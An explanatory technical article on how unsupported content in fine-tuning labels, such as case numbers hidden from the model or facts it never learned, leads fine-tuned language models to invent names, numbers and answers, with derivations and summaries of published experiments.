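# Causes of hallucinated content in fine-tuned language models

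## Fine-tuning, labels and unsupported content

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The software around it picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as summarising medical notes or answering customers.

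Fine-tuned models sometimes hallucinate, adding details to their answers that nobody supplied, such as an allergy, a docket number or a delivery date. One cause is the fine-tuning data, because the example answers often contain details that the model could not have derived from the prompt or its earlier training.

Companies still fine-tune widely, although OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to the service lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers can no longer start jobs from January 6, 2027. Fine-tuning continues elsewhere with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) describes how Thomson Reuters trained such a model further on its own data.

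### The training pair and the loss

A fine-tuning dataset is a list of pairs, each consisting of an input and a label. The input is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and descriptions of any software tools it can call. The label is the answer the developers want the model to reproduce for that input. Papers also call it the reference, the target or the completion, and it can be one word or several pages.

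OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists ten training pairs for a weather tool. The first input contains a user's question about the weather in San Francisco and a description of the tool, which needs a city with its country and a temperature format, either celsius or fahrenheit. The label is a tool call with the location "San Francisco, USA" and the format "celsius".

Training works on tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software cuts all text. At each position in the label, the training program reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that actually stands there, and it adjusts the model's parameters so that this probability rises. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, give the standard form of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a dataset of $N$ pairs it comes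 to:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

The outer sum runs over all pairs $(x,y)$ in the dataset, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the label. The label has $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of label tokens before it. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to $y_t$ given the input and the earlier label tokens. Dividing by $N$ gives the average per pair. A label token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01, so training pushes most strongly to raise the probability of the label tokens that the model rated least likely.

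This loss is usually called cross-entropy, and it measures how far the model's probabilities are from a target set of probabilities. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target assigns probability 1 to the label's token and 0 to every other token in the vocabulary. Let $z_k$ be the raw score that the model gives to token $k$ before it converts scores into probabilities, and $p_k$ the resulting probability. The slope of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the label's token and $p_k$ for any other. Each training step moves the scores against the slope, which raises the score of the label's token and lowers the scores of all the others.

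Most set-ups compute the loss only on the label. The formula in *Aegis* (2025), a work on errors in systems of several AI agents, multiplies each term by a mask that is 1 for response tokens and 0 for input tokens, so the model learns to produce answers but is not trained to predict the questions. Otherwise, the loss is the same as in the first, general phase of training, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out.

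No term in the formula checks whether $y_t$ follows from $x$. The model uses the input only to predict the label, and where the input doesn't help, the loss still pushes the probability of $y_t$ up. Xie and colleagues similarly criticize the standard loss for treating every token in the data as the ideal and only correct one. The loss also doesn't distinguish between two possible causes of low probability that they identify, a doubtful label and a gap in knowledge that fine-tuning should fill.

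### What it means for an input to support a label

Unsupported content is a name, number or statement, in a label or in a model's output, that the input neither states nor implies. This follows the definition that Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They asked people checking news summaries to mark any words that the article did not support, but not to mark paraphrases or sound inferences.

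In the weather example, the input implies the country in "San Francisco, USA" even though the user's question doesn't mention it, because anyone who knows the city can supply it and the tool's description calls for it. Strictly, the input doesn't support "celsius", since the description allows two formats, the user expressed no preference, and an American asking about San Francisco might well expect fahrenheit. However, all ten of OpenAI's labels use celsius, so a model can learn it as a fixed habit, which does no harm if the developer wants celsius. Unsupported content causes problems when it varies from pair to pair for reasons outside the input.

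When the task is to restate a source, researchers use a strict standard for what counts as unsupported. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) count "U.S." as unsupported when the source reads "Putin is president" and the output reads "Putin is U.S. president". Maynez and colleagues go further. Under their rules, "President Obama" is a fault in a summary if the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president but never connects the two, even though every reader would accept the phrase.

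For other tasks, the label can contain facts that are missing from the input. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* includes a training example in which the user asks how far away the Moon is and the label gives 384,400 kilometres. The developer expects the model to answer from what it learned in general training, so the useful check is whether it learned the fact. Developers therefore first need to decide whether a dataset's answers should come from the input or the model's memory. In summaries, extracted records and replies about a customer's own order, they should come from the input.

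### Contradicted, unmentioned, true and false

Unsupported content either contradicts the input or adds something the input does not mention. Researchers call the first intrinsic hallucination and the second extrinsic hallucination. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with a news text about vaccines. According to the text, the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, so a summary that gives 2021 contradicts it. A summary's claim that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine may be right or wrong, but readers cannot check it against the text, which does not mention China.

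Where people have counted carefully, human-written labels contain far more additions than contradictions. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators each read 500 BBC articles with the one-sentence introductions that journalists had written for them, which served as labels in a popular summarisation dataset. All three annotators agreed on at least one word of added material in 73.1% of the introductions, and on a word that misused material from the article in only 7.4%. In total, 76.9% of the labels had at least one of these faults. The journalists were still doing their job properly, because the introduction to a news story is supposed to give readers information they need to follow the rest, where it may not be repeated.

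Most of those additions were presumably true, but a true statement can still lack support in the source. For example, a doctor might write to a colleague after seeing a patient. The notes of the visit record the diagnosis and the prescription. The letter also says that the patient's mother had the same illness, which the patient mentioned on the way out and nobody wrote down. The remark is correct and medically useful. But if the doctor had mixed up two patients and the remark was false, neither a reader with only the notes nor a model training on pairs of notes and letters could tell. As labels, the true and false remarks have the same defect, which is that the notes don't support them.

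One output that Maynez and colleagues collected adds both a true detail and a false one to its source article. The article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. A fine-tuned model of the GPT family wrote of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and his bid to become Labour's candidate in 2016. The year was right, and the journalist's introduction also included it, but there was no Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin. Over 90% of the additions that models made in this study were wrong. The models came from papers published between 2017 and 2020, so the figure should not be applied to current ones, but it does show that true labels do little to guarantee true outputs.

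Maynez and colleagues defend true additions because background knowledge makes for better summaries. This is a reasonable standard for judging a finished summary, but when the summary is used as a training label, the standard ignores where the model would find the corresponding fact next time. A model may well have absorbed the year of a London election, which appears in thousands of public documents, but it has no access to a doctor's knowledge of a patient's mother's illness.

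Hallucination, in the sense that helps with cleaning a dataset, is unsupported content in a model's output. Other authors use the word differently, and their figures are not comparable without a look at the definition:

- Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated.
- Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, measure extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data, and keep factual error apart as a different problem. If a document claims that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true and, by their definition, hallucinated.
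- Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. An invented case number in a letter to a customer would not count at all.

### Two mismatches

A label-input mismatch is a training pair whose label contains content the input does not support. A knowledge mismatch is a training pair whose label contains a fact the model had not learned before fine-tuning.

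Anyone can find a label-input mismatch by reading the pair. A knowledge mismatch also depends on what the model knows, so the same question and answer may be harmless for a large model and faulty for a small one. Ji and colleagues name label-input mismatch as the main cause of data-related hallucination. OpenAI similarly warns its fine-tuning customers that a model "may learn to hallucinate information" if the labels compliment users on traits that the conversation never revealed.

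### A customer-service dataset

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to draft replies to its customers, using 10,000 pairs of a customer's message and the reply a human agent sent. Sixty percent of the replies include an eight-digit case number, which the agent took from the company's internal records. Every agent signs with a first name.

In one training pair, a customer writes that a kettle ordered on May 3 has not arrived. The reply apologises for the late kettle, gives the case number 48210937, promises news within two working days and ends with the name Maria. The customer's message supports the mentions of the kettle and the delay. It doesn't mention two working days, but if the company always makes this promise, it is a house rule, like the celsius in the weather tool. The case number was on the agent's screen and the name was on the agent's badge, but the model receives neither. They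 are hidden information, which is information that the writer of a label could see and the model cannot.

There is nothing wrong with the reply itself. The number is correct, the customer needed it, and a supervisor reviewing the archive for quality would pass all 6,000 replies that contain one. Developers also have good reason to use such an archive, and OpenAI lists historical and logged data among its recommended sources of examples. For example, VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, had further trained an open-weight model on years of its own service data. The company advertises the current version of Fin, its customer-service agent, as trained on millions of support interactions. The advertisement does not cover how far Intercom removed case numbers and names from that data.

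Names and identifiers are the clearest cases of unsupported content. An identifier is a string that picks out one thing and cannot be guessed, such as a case number, a user ID or a file name. An eight-digit identifier has 100 million possible values, and a customer's complaint about a kettle does not help narrow them down. A guess at a support agent's first name will sometimes be right, since a team has a limited number of agents, but the complaint does not contain the name either. Careful readers will also agree on whether a message contains 48210937 even if they disagree on whether an article implies "President Obama".

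Wrong names and numbers are also harder to notice than mistakes in grammar or tone, because they read as well as the correct ones. For example, 48210973 fits a sentence as well as 48210937. Common automatic scores do not reliably catch these errors. For the article about Zac Goldsmith, one system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The first name, party and event were all wrong, but the output still scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which counts the words that an output shares with the label. A model fine-tuned on the company's archive learns to include case numbers in its replies, and a customer who receives an invented one has no reason to doubt it until an agent looks it up and finds somebody else's complaint or no record.

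## Why training on unsupported labels makes a model invent names and numbers

A model fine-tuned on the company's archive invents case numbers because its loss is lowest when it includes them as often as the agents did. It has no access to the agents' screens, so it can learn only how often a number appears, where it goes in the reply and what it looks like.

### Averaging over what the model cannot see

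Consider all the training pairs that give the model the same grounds for predicting the next token, such as complaints about late parcels where the reply has just apologised. Let $f_k$ be the share of these pairs in which the label continues with token $k$. The slope of the loss, $p_k - 1$ where $k$ is the label's token and $p_k$ elsewhere, then averages out to:

$$f_k(p_k - 1) + (1 - f_k)\,p_k = p_k - f_k$$

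Training raises the score of $k$ when the model's probability $p_k$ is below the label frequency $f_k$ and lowers it when $p_k$ is above $f_k$, so the model's probabilities eventually match the frequencies in the labels.

The same holds for whole labels. Let $z$ be the hidden information, here the customer's record. Let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability of a particular record given the message $x$, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ the probability that an agent who sees both writes the reply $y$. The average loss is lowest when:

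$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The best the model can do is average over all the records the agent might have had open, weighting each by how likely it is given the message.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one of which holds a prize. An expert learns which box holds the prize and opens it. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not on what the expert learned, opens each box half the time. The paper also shows that drawing an action from the average is the same as drawing a value of $z$ at random and then acting like an expert who had seen it. The fine-tuned model therefore writes like an agent that is looking at a record picked at random.

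The lowest achievable loss on new pairs is not zero. It has two parts:

$$\min L = H(Y \mid X, Z) + I(Y; Z \mid X)$$

$H(Y \mid X, Z)$ is the uncertainty about the reply that remains once both the message and the record are known, such as whether the agent writes "sorry" or "apologies". $I(Y; Z \mid X)$, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the record helps to predict the reply once the message is known. Neither part depends on the model's parameters. More data helps the model estimate the average more accurately, but it doesn't reduce the extra loss from not seeing the record.

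*PAST* (2026) gives a small example of this problem. A teacher knows the outcome of a fair coin toss and repeats it at every position of its answer, so its answer is always correct. The student model sees only the earlier tokens of its own attempt and already gives each outcome a probability of one half, which is optimal, so training on the teacher's perfect answers does not change the student.

The floor also appears in real training runs. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a problem with a worked solution, while the student sees only the problem and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The gap between the two shrank for a few steps, then stayed near its starting level. When the teacher was a separate model that saw only the problem, the gap kept falling. Hossain,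 Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the same result and add that the best student is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), researchers who study how to imitate better-informed experts call this shortfall an imitation gap.

This kind of leakage seems possible in ordinary fine-tuning too, although Yang and colleagues list it as "not applicable" there. The algebra only requires that whoever wrote the label saw more than the model does, and a customer-service agent did.

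### The cost of a case number

Suppose that 60% of the training replies contain a case number, and nothing in the customers' messages predicts which ones. Where the number would appear, the trained model gives a probability of 0.6 to the words that introduce it. About 60% of new replies will then contain a number if the software samples from the model's probabilities, but nearly all of them will if it always picks the most likely token.

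The model can only guess the digits. If they are evenly spread, each has a probability of one in ten and adds $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of the loss with natural logarithms), to the loss. Eight digits add $8 \ln 10$, about 18.4 nats. Many models process digits in groups of two or three, which changes the number of guesses but not the total loss. Sixty ordinary words that the model predicts with a probability of 0.9 add a total of about 6 nats. Late in training, a single case number can therefore account for more of a reply's loss than the rest of the text.

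Leaving the number out would give the model a higher loss. A model that gives the introductory words a probability of 0.6, their true frequency, has an average loss of 0.67 nats on that decision. If it avoids those words and gives them a probability of only 0.01, its average loss rises to about 2.8 nats. No label in the archive includes a statement that the number is unavailable, so training also pushes the probability of such a statement towards zero.

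Case numbers in real archives are rarely random. If the company issues them in order, all the numbers from one year may begin with 48, and the model will learn these two digits the same way it learns the company's greeting. The numbers it invents will then look more convincing and be more likely to belong to another customer.

The result is different for names because there are few of them. Suppose Maria signed 30% of the training replies and no colleague signed as many. With sampling, her name appears under about 30% of the new replies. If the software always picks the most likely token, her name appears under all of them.

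### Reciting numbers from the training data

The loss floor applies to new messages. On the training pairs, a model can get below it by memorising which number went with which message, and every pass over the data gives it more opportunity to do so. It may then give one customer's real number to another customer with a similar complaint.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyses how this kind of spillover could happen. One training step on an input $x$ with label $y$ also changes the probability of some other answer $y'$ to some other input $x'$, by roughly:

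$$\Delta \log P_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\, \mathcal{K}\, \mathcal{G}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's probabilities and the label, the same slopes as above. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two examples are, judged by how parameter changes affect the model's scores on each. $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for probabilities having to add up to one. When $\mathcal{K}$ is large, a step that makes $y$ more likely also makes similar answers more likely.

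Ren fine-tuned six models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of prompts and preferred answers, and tracked the probabilities of many alternative answers to 500 of the prompts. Rephrasings of the correct answer first became more likely, then less likely as the models came to favor the label's exact wording. Scrambled, ungrammatical answers became steadily less likely. But the correct answer to a *different* training question became more likely throughout training, even though it didn't fit the prompt. Ren attributes this to that answer's resemblance to the right one and to the training on its own question.

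In the customer-service archive, every reply correctly answers another customer's complaint, and the complaints are similar. But Ren called the link to hallucination hypothetical and measured probabilities rather than the text the models generated.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) showed in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* that a translation model can copy training sentences verbatim when given new inputs. They paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones and added these pairs to a training set. When they gave the model 21 German sentences it had never seen, it translated eight of them with an exact copy of an English sentence from the training data. In the opposite direction, it copied in only two of 21 cases. Each copied sentence had occurred a thousand times, whereas a case number typically occurs once per pass through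 the data, so the experiment does not show how often a model would reproduce an identifier.

### The right format with arbitrary content

If this account is correct, unsupported content in a model's outputs should match the format of the labels but have arbitrary values. It should appear at a rate that follows its rate in the labels, and it should disappear when developers supply the missing field in both training and use.

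Yang and colleagues trained models that picked up the teacher's format of citing a "reference solution" while solving problems, although only the teacher had ever seen one. In one answer, a model stated that the reference solution used nine values and based its calculation on that.

Arbitrary content should also tend to have lower token probabilities, because a model that is guessing spreads its probability over many options. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) reports that, on average, the token that begins a hallucinated passage has a lower probability than the tokens around it. The words after it can be quite probable again, since a surname is easier to predict once a first name is in place.

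The guesses are sometimes right. According to *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021), 30% of the names and other entities in summaries by the 2019 model BART had no support in the article, but half of these were true. This is consistent with the derivation, because how good a guess is depends on $p(z \mid x)$, which can be high for a politician's party but not for a case number.

### A rate that follows the labels

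*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) compared the rate of unsupported content in labels with the rate in model outputs. The study used three datasets of conversations in which one speaker was supposed to draw on a passage of background text. Two linguists read 200 of the human replies from each dataset and marked everything the passage did not support, including true facts and personal opinions. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the linguists judged 200 replies from each model in the same way.

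| Replies with unsupported content | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT2 is a general language model from 2019. DoHA processes the background text separately from the conversation, and CTRL is GPT2 with extra control tokens that steer it towards supported content. In samples of 200, differences of less than about nine points could be chance. GPT2 had a clearly higher rate of unsupported content than its labels on all three datasets, and DoHA did on one. The other rates were close to those of the labels, except that CTRL's was far lower on Wizard of Wikipedia. However, 42% of CTRL's replies on that dataset were supported statements that did not fit the conversation, mostly chunks copied from the passage.

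In most cases in this comparison, models trained on unsupported labels produced unsupported content at least as often as it appeared in the labels. The comparison included no models trained on clean labels, so the labels might not be the only cause. The models are also small by current standards.

Raunak and colleagues did vary the labels. They trained small translation models from scratch on 160,000 German-English pairs from a collection of translated talks. One model got only these pairs, while the others also got 21,000 mismatched pairs from a different collection, about 12% of their total. The mismatched pairs made little difference to BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. On new sentences from the talks, it was 33.65 without them and between 33.26 and 34.03 with them.

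The damage appeared on 21 German sentences resembling those in the mismatched pairs. The model trained on clean data hallucinated on none of them. A model trained on mismatches that were all different hallucinated on seven, and the one that saw the same English sentences a thousand times each hallucinated on nine. This fits the derivation, because the model learns a separate average for each kind of input. The labels were nearly all wrong for inputs like these 21 and nearly all right for the talks. A good average score on test data can therefore hide a fault in the dataset that is confined to one kind of customer or document.

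In one of the patterns, which comes close to the formula, Raunak and colleagues paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 different, unrelated English ones, so that the input revealed nothing about the label. When they gave the model these 21 sentences again, it produced loops of common phrases for 16 of them, along the lines of "the us, for example, has been in the past". An average of a thousand unrelated sentences contains little besides the word sequences they share.

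Wrong labels are also more likely to affect a model's output when they agree with each other. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced 20% to 40% of the labels with wrong ones. At 40%, the translation BLEU score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fell only from 51.95 to 50.37. The wrong labels were unrelated sentences, each with a tiny share of the probability, so the correct translation remained the most likely. But in sentiment classification, every wrong label for a positive review is the same word, "negative", and the accuracy of a small Qwen2 model dropped from 94% to 58%. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, also found that models give more confident wrong answers when more of the training data is wrong and when the wrong data is more consistent.

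The question-answering results fit this explanation less well. The wrong answers came from all over the dataset, so they should have cancelled out as in translation, but Qwen2's score fell from 68 to 50. Llama-2's scores are erratic, at 52 with 30% wrong labels and 74 with 40%, so chance may play a large part.

### Learned late in training

The derivation describes only the end result of training, not how the model gets there. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved BART and a similar model, PEGASUS, at ten stages of fine-tuning on news summaries. They had expected factual errors to decline with training, but errors gradually increased on XSum, the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues examined.

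The models learned early to copy words from the article. They learned the unsupported words in the labels later, and gave them lower probabilities throughout training. In one example, an article reported a suspect package at the offices of a Northern Irish politician. The model soon predicted "package" in the label with high confidence, but only later predicted "Party", which the article didn't support.

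ROUGE, the usual quality score for summaries, doesn't reveal the problem. After 10% of the training, BART's summaries already reworded the articles about as much as the labels did. Over the rest of the training, its ROUGE-1 score rose from 41.9 to 44.7, but the share of sentences with factual errors rose too. Matching the label's unsupported words also raises the score, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring version may pick one that invents more. Goyal and colleagues used another trained model to count the errors, so the trend is more reliable than the exact rates.

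### Supplying the missing information

If the input contains $z$, the model does not have to average over possible values of $z$. In the example of the boxes, a model that sees which box holds the prize learns to open it. *ViCuR* (2026) proves more generally that, for models that read images, the additional term in the loss is zero if the input fully determines the teacher's extra information. The student may still fail to find that information in the image, but training can improve this skill.

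For the customer-service model, this means putting the case number and the agent's name into every input. Copying eight digits from the input adds almost no loss, so the 18.4 nats disappear, and copying now gives a lower loss than guessing. The software must also supply both fields when the model is in use. If the case-number field is empty and the training data had no such cases, the derivation doesn't determine what the model will do, and the model has still learned to include a number.

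This prediction has less experimental support than the others. *DOPD* (2026) compares training runs in which only the teacher, only the student or both had the extra information. When only one had it, performance improved slightly at first and then deteriorated. When both had it, the teacher's apparent advantage vanished, as the theory predicts, but the student also learned little of general use. The experiment measured task performance rather than invented content, so it supports the cure only indirectly.

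### Where amplification goes beyond the derivation

A model at the training optimum, sampled without any adjustment, would produce unsupported content exactly as often as its labels contain it. In the study by Dziri and colleagues, GPT2's rate was 15 to 19 points higher than the rate in its labels, so the excess needs a further explanation.

The way the software chose tokens may be part of the cause. Dziri and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6, which keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.6 and discards the rest. If the first word of the case-number sentence has a probability of 0.6, the software discards every alternative and every reply gets a number. If only 40% of the archive's replies had contained a number, the same setting could have removed numbers altogether. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*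 (2022) offers a related hypothesis, that models favor text that was frequent in training when they are uncertain.

Dziri and colleagues suspect the opposite, that the most likely continuation is usually correct and sampling leads the model away from it. Both views could be true in different parts of a reply, but Dziri and colleagues did not test any of their explanations.

A model may also be too weak to use its input. A small model that cannot connect the background passage to the conversation will guess even at facts the passage contains. This could explain why fully unsupported replies on Wizard of Wikipedia rose from 19.7% in the labels to 66.0% in GPT2's output, while partly unsupported ones fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. DoHA, which processes the passage separately, produced 39.6% fully unsupported replies. A stronger current model should have less trouble using its input, but like GPT2,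 it cannot see the agent's screen.

The model may also invent details because it treats its own guesses as evidence. During training, the text before each token comes from the label, where a case number reliably indicates that the agent had the record open. In use, the model writes the number itself. Ortega and colleagues show that a model in this position, after opening a box at random, is wrongly certain that the prize will be inside. Similarly, a customer-service model that has invented a case number may go on to report details from the parcel's record when the customer replies.

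Yang and colleagues point to the training process, in which each step pulls the model towards one particular value of the hidden information. These pulls cancel out over all pairs, but the model learns from small batches one after another, and what it learns from one batch affects the next. In their experiments, references to the unseen solution kept increasing over 100 steps, long after the gap to the teacher had stopped shrinking. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps. The problem was worst when they replaced the teacher's full set of probabilities with its single most likely token. Ordinary fine-tuning also uses single tokens as targets, although Yang and colleagues didn't test it with human-written labels.

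Amplification can also build up across models when developers use one model's outputs as labels for the next. Raunak and colleagues had their translation models translate the original training sentences again and used an automatic detector to count suspicious outputs. The detector flagged 41 pairs in the original data, 120 in the translations by the model with no added mismatches, and 688 in the translations by the model that had seen the same English sentences paired with a thousand German ones each. A company that adds its model's replies to next year's training archive would mix invented case numbers with real ones, and a model trained on that archive cannot distinguish them.

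## Labels that state facts the model does not know

Some customers in the company's archive ask general questions, such as which plug adapter a kettle needs in Belize. The agents answer from their own knowledge, but the model has to answer from what it learned in general training. If that included plugs in Belize, an agent's reply shows the model how to phrase the answer. Otherwise, the reply is a knowledge mismatch, even though it is correct.

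### Copying someone who knows more

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) argues that behaviour cloning, which trains a model on an expert's demonstrations, makes the model overconfident wherever the expert knows more than it does. For example, people with good common sense rarely need to ask about everyday matters. A model that copies them asks just as rarely, although it knows less and should ask more often. It guesses the missing information, then acts as confidently as if it had observed that information.

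This is the averaging over hidden information described above, but Gao extended the argument to cases where the expert and the model see the same input. Suppose both can use a calculator for a small penalty, and the expert is better at mental arithmetic than the model. A model that copies the expert will use the calculator too rarely and get sums wrong. Gao also pointed out that the failure is silent, because developers cannot tell from the model's behaviour which piece of information they forgot to supply.

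John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to facts in a 2023 talk. The Decoder reported his example, a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the correct label "Solo". Training on this pair teaches a model to answer correctly if it already has the fact, but otherwise teaches it to answer anyway. Schulman expected the same problem when developers fine-tune a small model on the answers of a larger one such as ChatGPT.

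The argument assumes that the model generalises from such pairs. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out Schulman's reasoning at length and noted that the model might instead memorise the pair, which does no harm but little good. If it generalises, it learns to make things up. Goldberg limited the argument to questions that the model should answer from memory, and considered fine-tuning very effective for tasks based on a supplied text, which is true only if the labels state only what is in the text.

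### Wrong answers that imitate the labels

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what models learn from questions they cannot answer. On familiar questions, a model can lower its loss by using associations it already has. On unfamiliar ones, it can still lower the loss by predicting the kind of label that such questions usually have. The best prediction that ignores the question altogether is:

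$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, $P_{\text{unf}}$ matches how often each label occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues called $P_{\text{unf}}$ a "blind guess" and predicted that models would default to it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

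Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on exam questions with four answers, A to D. In the first training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both resulting models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second towards equal probabilities for B and C only.

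A similar experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with the label "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, increasingly abstained instead. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity. It abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Adding abstentions to a dataset therefore helps only if they are attached to questions that the model being trained cannot answer.

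Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested Schulman's prediction about small models that learn from larger ones. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on trivia questions. Each label was the labeling model's own answer if that answer was correct, and "I don't know" otherwise. With labels from a 13-billion-parameter model, the small model gave on average 125% more wrong answers and 11% more correct ones than with labels it had produced itself.

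After five passes through the data, the larger model's labels had raised the small model's correct answers from 6,614 to 7,475 and its wrong answers from 426 to 1,134, out of 17,524 test questions. In total, the small model attempted 1,569 more questions. However, the larger model's labels also contained fewer abstentions, so the small model may have guessed more often simply because it saw "I don't know" less often.

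### Sorting facts into known and unknown

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on labels that state unknown facts makes a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and simple questions about people, places and works, such as "Where is Benedict located?"

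To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer correct with all ten sets | 24% |
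| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer correct with some sets | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer never correct, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | No correct answer at all | 36% |

The Unknown category seems reliable, because fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts. The models learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the models had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the models had learned the whole training set, and the unknown examples had lowered test accuracy in proportion to their share.

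A simple formula describes the relationship, with accuracy in percent:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

The model also lost facts it had known well. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from the training set. For example, learning unknown locations could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

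### Forgetting through interference

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and explained the result differently. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tracked its accuracy on other well-known facts that they kept out of training. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points lower when trained with the unknown facts than without them.

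This decline could come from the habit that Gekhman and colleagues described, from a lack of space, if new facts push out old ones, or from interference, if learning a new fact disturbs similar stored facts. To separate these three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

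The model learned all the invented facts, whether they were about name-like places or random identifiers. Training on a million facts about name-like places reduced accuracy on the held-out facts by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by between 0 and 4 points at every size from a thousand facts to a million. A habit of answering without knowledge, or a shortage of space, should have caused similar losses with both kinds of names.

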